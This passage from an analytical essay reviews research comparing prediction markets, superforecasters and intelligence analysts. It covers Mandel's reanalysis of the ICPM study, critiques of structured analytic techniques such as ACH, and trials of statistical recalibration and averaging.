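2. an imputed forecast, meaning the probability that the reader thought the report implied;
3. a second imputed forecast, which took account of events since the report appeared;
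4. the reader's own forecast again, after reading the report.

No reader covered every question, and there were 258 sets of forecasts. Stastny and Lehner compared each imputed forecast with the market's price on the day the reader submitted it. On average, the first imputed forecasts missed the outcome by 41.6 percentage points and the market missed by 30.2.

The market's traders had the advantage of newer information, because they saw the questions 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But Stastny and Lehner found that the market's lead was smaller when the delay was longer. When the readers took account of current events, their average error fell only slightly, to 0.394. Stastny and Lehner concluded that newer information could explain at most part of the market's lead, and they thought the forecasting method was the more likely cause.

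### Mandel's reanalysis

Mandel agreed that the imputed forecasts were less accurate than the market, but he doubted that they measured the accuracy of the reports. His main evidence is a comparison of the market with all four kinds of forecast, using one-sided Brier scores. In the table, a p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the two sources were equally accurate.

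| Forecast | Mean Brier score | p-value for the difference from the ICPM |
|---|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.188 | |
| Readers' own, before the report | 0.194 | 0.740 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 | 0.001 |
| Imputed, with current events | 0.238 | 0.012 |
| Readers' own, after the report | 0.150 | 0.087 |

The first imputed forecasts did no better than answering 50 per cent every time, which scores 0.25. Either the specialists' reports were almost useless as forecasts or something went wrong when readers converted their wording into probabilities.

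Mandel argues for the second explanation. Extracting one probability from a whole report is hard, and the readers had just written down their own answer to the same question on the same scale. He compares them to judges, who cannot fully disregard inadmissible evidence even when they know they should. If readers relied on their own views, or overcorrected while trying not to, their imputed forecasts would represent the report poorly.

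Stastny and Lehner had anticipated this problem. They found that a reader's own forecast and imputed forecast fell on the same side of the average imputed forecast for that question 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. They judged that readers had done "a reasonable job" of setting their own views aside. Mandel used a more standard measure and found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own forecasts and their imputed ones. When he compared the five readers' average Brier scores on the two sets of forecasts, the correlation was 0.98. The more accurate a reader's own forecasts were, the more accurate the forecasts that reader imputed to the reports.

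He also noted that the readers' first forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, even though each reader had worked alone. He concluded that Stastny and Lehner "effectively compared the ICPM forecasts to five out-of-market analysts", not to the reports. If he is right, the study does not support the idea that the market's crowd was more accurate than individual analysts.

The finding that readers and the market were equally accurate is uncertain, because a p-value of 0.740 does not establish equality. Mandel's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from the readers scoring roughly 0.03 better than the market to 0.04 worse. A difference of 0.04 would be about a fifth of the market's score. The true uncertainty is greater, since the calculation treats 258 forecasts from five people as independent.

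The correlation of 0.98 is based on only five data points. The readers also answered different sets of questions, so anyone who got hard ones would tend to score badly on both tasks. That alone could produce a high correlation, even if the readers' opinions didn't affect the imputed forecasts.

The result for the readers' updated forecasts looks doubtful for another reason. Mandel reports a mean of 0.150 and a standard deviation of 0.355. For scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.36, and a figure so close to it would require almost every forecast to be either exactly right or completely wrong. Experienced analysts are unlikely to have answered 0 or 100 per cent nearly every time, so one of the figures may be an error. Mandel's suggestion that the updated forecasts were "marginally more accurate" than the market depends on this result, though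 his case against the imputed forecasts does not.

### Stastny and Lehner's reply

Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same event should be correlated even if neither influences the other. For example, if someone guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies the forecasts from a weather website without error, the two lists will be highly correlated because both will show warm summers and cold winters.

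To separate this effect from bias, they compared each reader's imputed forecasts with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced the imputed ones. The correlation averaged 0.26 between different readers and 0.43 within the same reader. From the difference in squares (0.43² − 0.26² ≈ 0.12), they estimated that readers' own views accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in imputed forecasts. This is a good answer to Mandel's figure of 0.52, though the estimate is rough, since the correlations between individual pairs of readers ranged from 0.02 to 0.63.

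Lehner and Stastny also argue that a report written in words may have no correct probability for readers to recover, because an analyst who writes "fair chance" may have meant nothing more exact. They therefore set out to measure the accuracy of reports as readers understood them. If readers' own views colour that understanding, this helps to explain the inaccuracy but does not reduce it.

That is a reasonable defence of their study, but it doesn't show that analysts forecast worse than a crowd. A vague report can misinform a policymaker even if the analysts who wrote it forecast well. To compare analysts with a crowd, we need to know what the analysts believed, and the imputed forecasts are a poor guide to that. Stastny and Lehner found that imputed probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered. Even if the readers were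 unbiased, they often disagreed about what the reports were forecasting.

Mandel does not dispute the GJP's lead over the ICPM, but his commentary affects how we should interpret it. If the market was no more accurate than experienced analysts working alone, pooling many people's forecasts added little accuracy, which fits Arb's view that better pooling might have narrowed the gap. In that case, the GJP's pooled forecasts would have beaten a benchmark about as accurate as a typical experienced analyst, which is still an achievement, but a smaller one than beating the best forecast the intelligence community could produce.

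### Evidence from other experts, and a direct trial

Some studies have put the same questions to forecasters and to experts outside intelligence. A review found only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished analysis in which the forecasters led by about 3 per cent.

A larger comparison has since come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in the risks under discussion. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better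 than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

This is evidence against a general rule that superforecasters beat experts. However, it is not a test of intelligence analysts, who work with secret information and write for particular readers. The sample of 38 questions may also be too small to detect a modest difference.

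Mandel proposes a more direct trial. Researchers would post a set of questions on the ICPM and give the same questions to individual analysts or small teams, who would forecast in their usual way. Some analysts would use the seven verbal probability terms in US intelligence standards. Researchers could convert these into numbers by asking the analysts or their readers what each term means, or by taking the midpoint of its official range. Other analysts would give numbers from the start. Comparing the groups would show how much accuracy depends on the wording and how much on the market, without anyone having to guess what a report implied.

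He also wants agencies to test the most promising methods from ACE and later IARPA programmes against traditional analysis. He thinks such trials are simple to design but hard to run, mainly because agencies so rarely allow them. His proposed groups do not include superforecasters. Adding them, and using the same algorithm to pool each group's forecasts, would test the 30 per cent claim directly.

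## What Mandel and Tetlock argue together about improving intelligence work

Mandel and Tetlock agree that agencies should test forecasting methods on their own analysts. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel, Mellers and Tetlock (2015) recommended that agencies regularly measure how accurate their forecasts are. Mandel and Tetlock later repeated this recommendation, criticized how agencies train analysts, and proposed correcting analysts' judgments statistically.

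### Whether superforecasters have good judgment in general

Superforecasters would be a better model for intelligence work if their skill extended beyond tournament questions. Mandel, Tetlock and Mellers helped test this in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, the 2017 paper that repeated the 30 per cent claim. Mellers and colleagues gave two online surveys, six months apart, to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournaments and University of Pennsylvania undergraduates. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 students, and the second had 67, 90 and 186.

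Several problems had a correct answer that follows from probability theory. One concerned a 40-year-old woman with a positive mammogram. One per cent of women her age have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it would test positive, so the probability that she has cancer is 80/1,030, or about 8 per cent. In another problem, participants intercepted a message and could steal two of four records to work out which of two teams had sent it. A pair of records was useful if it covered the same feature for both teams, such as how often each used a particular cipher.

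The shares of correct answers on some of the problems were as follows.

| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Rejecting a test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Choosing a useful pair of records | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Finding the chance that an engine part is cracked | 46% | 19% | 6% |

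The superforecasters' lead was not statistically significant for the stolen records, and their lead over regular forecasters was not significant for the needless medical test either. When superforecasters got a probability problem wrong, their answers were usually as far off as other people's wrong answers.

Participants also read sentences from an imaginary intelligence report and said what number they thought phrases such as "likely" stood for, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. Superforecasters put "almost impossible" and "almost certain" further apart than the others did, and generally gave narrower ranges. But the event a phrase described affected their interpretation of it about as much as it affected everyone else's.

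These results suggest that good forecasters also tend to reason well about other problems, though the skills were only weakly related, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.39. A combined score correlated more strongly with being a superforecaster, at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. However, the comparison group included undergraduates, who were about 17 years younger than the forecasters and had no degrees, so education may explain part of that relationship.

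The study doesn't show that superforecasters would do well in an agency. No intelligence analysts took part. The regular forecasters had worked alone without training in probability, while the superforecasters had worked in elite teams, so this difference in experience may explain some of the superforecasters' lead. The puzzles also supplied every fact needed to solve them, but analysts have to find the facts and decide which sources to believe.

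### The case against structured analytic techniques

Mandel and Tetlock's main criticism is of structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to protect analysts from common reasoning errors. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, and others developed them from their experience of intelligence work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required agencies to use them. Other Western countries made similar reforms.

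One of the best-known techniques is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst puts the hypotheses in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then rates from −2 to 2 how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Suppose four items strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has almost no support and one item mildly against it. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher.

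According to Mandel and Tetlock, agencies adopted such techniques because respected insiders found them sensible, without evidence that they worked. When colleagues suggested testing ACH in 2010, Heuer replied that common sense was enough to justify it, and that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not reproduce exactly how agencies use it. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) of RAND, a US policy research organisation, also found little evidence that the techniques improved analysis, and reported that agencies had made little effort to find out. They note that agencies also use the techniques to make analysts' reasoning clearer to readers, a possible benefit that accuracy scores would not measure.

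Mandel and Tetlock also object that training treats bias as running in only one direction. Analysts learn to guard against overconfidence but hear little about underconfidence, the main fault that Mandel and Barnes found in Canadian forecasts. If an analyst says 75 per cent when the evidence justifies 90, a warning against overconfidence could make the forecast worse. Mandel and Tetlock expect such general warnings to make analysts more cautious about everything instead of more careful. This is still a hypothesis, because the Canadian data show that analysts were underconfident but not that their training was the cause.

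Their other objection is that agencies neglect noise. Mandel and Tetlock developed this point with Welton Chang and Elissabeth Berdini, arguing that a procedure with many subjective steps gives random error many chances to enter and accumulate. ACH, for example, does not define "consistent", so one analyst may take it to mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and another how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence.

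Small differences in how analysts use the scale can also change the result. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give an example in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Three analysts agree that five items of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. They differ only in how strong evidence must be to be rated −2.

| Analyst's threshold for a −2 | Total for A | Ratings for B | Total for B | Ranked first |
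|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −5 | −2, −2, −2 | −6 | A |
| Medium | −5 | −2, −2, −1 | −5 | Tie |
| High | −5 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | B |

The analysts reach three different conclusions even though they agree about the evidence. (The paper itself prints the first and last rankings the wrong way round.)

Mandel and Tetlock propose that agencies also correct judgments after analysts have made them, by recalibrating and averaging forecasts. Both methods have stronger evidence than ACH does. That evidence comes from the ACE tournament and, for recalibration, also from the Canadian forecasts. Mandel and Tetlock still want trials inside agencies, since a method that works in a tournament may fail in practice. They argue that even a tiny reduction in the chance of a trillion-dollar mistake would justify spending millions on the research. Lowering that chance by one in 100,000, for instance, would be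 worth $10 million on average.

### A test with British analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH and statistical correction on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to train in ACH and then use it. The other half had not yet been trained and could work as they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the local population, and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, 10 per cent of people in two of the tribes were under 40, compared with 90 per cent in the other two. They also knew which of the characteristics the detainee had.

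To find the correct probabilities, the researchers multiplied each tribe's share of the population by the probability of each thing known about the detainee, then rescaled the results to add up to 100 per cent, which gave 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent. The calculation assumes that the characteristics are independent within each tribe, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. They then measured how far the analysts' answers were from these figures.

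| Source of the probabilities | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts not using ACH | 21 |
| All analysts | 23 |
| All analysts, after making each person's answers add up to 100% | 15 |
| The same adjusted answers, averaged across all 50 analysts | 9 |

ACH didn't make the analysts more accurate. The confidence interval runs from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but this didn't lead to better probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that ACH can depart from probability theory when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as they did here.

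Mandel and his co-authors also conclude that ACH can do harm, but their evidence for this is weaker. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. The total averaged 177 per cent among analysts who used ACH and 154 per cent among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mandel and Tetlock nevertheless describe the ACH group as significantly more prone to this kind of error. Wrong totals did account for a significantly larger share of inaccuracy in the ACH group (73 per cent) than in the other group (50 per cent).

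The statistical corrections made a larger difference. If an analyst answered 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which adds up to 120, the researchers replaced the answers with 15, 25, 35 and 25, the closest set that adds up to 100. This reduced the average error by 35 per cent, and averaging across all the analysts brought the reduction to 61 per cent. Groups of three achieved most of the gain from averaging. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help, although it had in earlier research.

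These gains look smaller beside some simple alternatives. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have had an average error of 13.5 points, slightly lower than the typical analyst's after adjustment. Someone who gave each tribe's share of the population would have had an error of 9.5 points, about the same as the pooled analysts. The researchers also found that averaging random numbers reduced error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, so much of the improvement came from cancelling out scatter rather than combining knowledge. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which did not happen with random numbers.

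Defenders of ACH could object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should help with harder problems if it doesn't help with this one. Their reply is not fully convincing, because ACH is partly meant to make analysts consider explanations they would otherwise overlook, and the researchers had supplied all four hypotheses. The artificial task is also a reason for caution about the statistical corrections, which relied on the same complete list and on analysts giving numbers.

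### From a tournament to an agency

Agencies would have to change how they work before they could use most of these methods. Tournament organisers write questions with deadlines and clear outcomes. In agencies, managers often assign analysts their topics, and much of what analysts write is not a simple forecast.

Some forecasts are also too vague to score. In an invented report from Stastny and Lehner's study, analysts "cannot rule out" that members of one group "might seek to confront" another group's militia, which "could prompt a violent response". Stastny and Lehner suggest asking several readers what probability of widespread violence the report implies. If the answers are close together, their average is a fair reading of the text, but if they are far apart, the report did not make a meaningful forecast.

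Probability words can make a forecast ambiguous even when the question is clear. In 1951, US analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In the surveys by Mellers and colleagues, even superforecasters thought "likely" could plausibly cover a range of about 34 percentage points.

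Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, used data from the Canadian studies to examine what happens when readers interpret such words for themselves. They found that readers' interpretations came at a "substantial cost to accuracy", although the forecasts themselves were accurate whether or not the analysts had attached numbers to them. Readers who misunderstand a good forecast can therefore lose much of its benefit.

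The Brier score shows how this happens. If the true probability of an event is *q* and a reader takes the forecast to mean *f*, the misunderstanding adds (*f* − *q*)² to the expected one-sided score. For example, if an analyst correctly judges an event to be 90 per cent likely but describes it in words that a reader takes to mean 70 per cent, the expected score rises from 0.09 to 0.13. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies use numbers, though Mellers and colleagues note that analysts prefer words.

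Mandel and Irwin also report that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. Without a record of outcomes, an agency doesn't know whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident, so it can't tell which way to recalibrate their forecasts. It also can't give more weight to the analysts with the best records. It can still take a simple average, but only if several analysts forecast the same question.

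Agencies may resist these changes. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, reports that attempts to bring forecasting training and numerical probabilities into US intelligence analysis "have fallen flat", largely because of internal politics. It recommends introducing crowd forecasting to complement traditional analysis.

In the RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) also argue that forecasting should supplement existing methods. They want agencies to combine it with structured techniques, scenario planning and exercises in which a "red team" challenges the analysis. Agencies may find this approach easier to accept, but it does not answer Mandel and Tetlock's criticism of the techniques themselves. Mandel and Tetlock don't propose replacing analysts either,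 but they reject the idea that an imperfect technique must be better than nothing. An agency could find out whether a given technique helps by scoring forecasts from analysts who use it and from analysts who do not.

In more recent work, Mandel and Irwin suggest testing statistical corrections on the ICPM's records and on data from Cosmic Bazaar, a British government forecasting platform. They also propose studying whether better sleep, exercise and nutrition, or supplements meant to aid concentration, would improve analysts' thinking. Some evidence supports these measures in other settings, but Mandel and Irwin write that nobody has tried them in intelligence analysis.

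### Why Mandel can support the methods and doubt the comparisons

Mandel can recommend pooling and scorekeeping without accepting that the ICPM beat intelligence reports, since both practices might help even analysts who already forecast well. In his 2019 commentary on the ICPM, he wrote that his scepticism did not reflect his "ideological priors", because he had already urged agencies to consider recalibration and pooling. He had also recommended open monitoring of accuracy, which he thought the ICPM could provide.

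Mandel's view of Stastny and Lehner's study seems to have changed. In November 2018 he, Karvetski and Dhami cited the study as evidence that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis, and used it as an example of what agencies could gain from pooling. In May 2019 he published the reanalysis that disputed this result.
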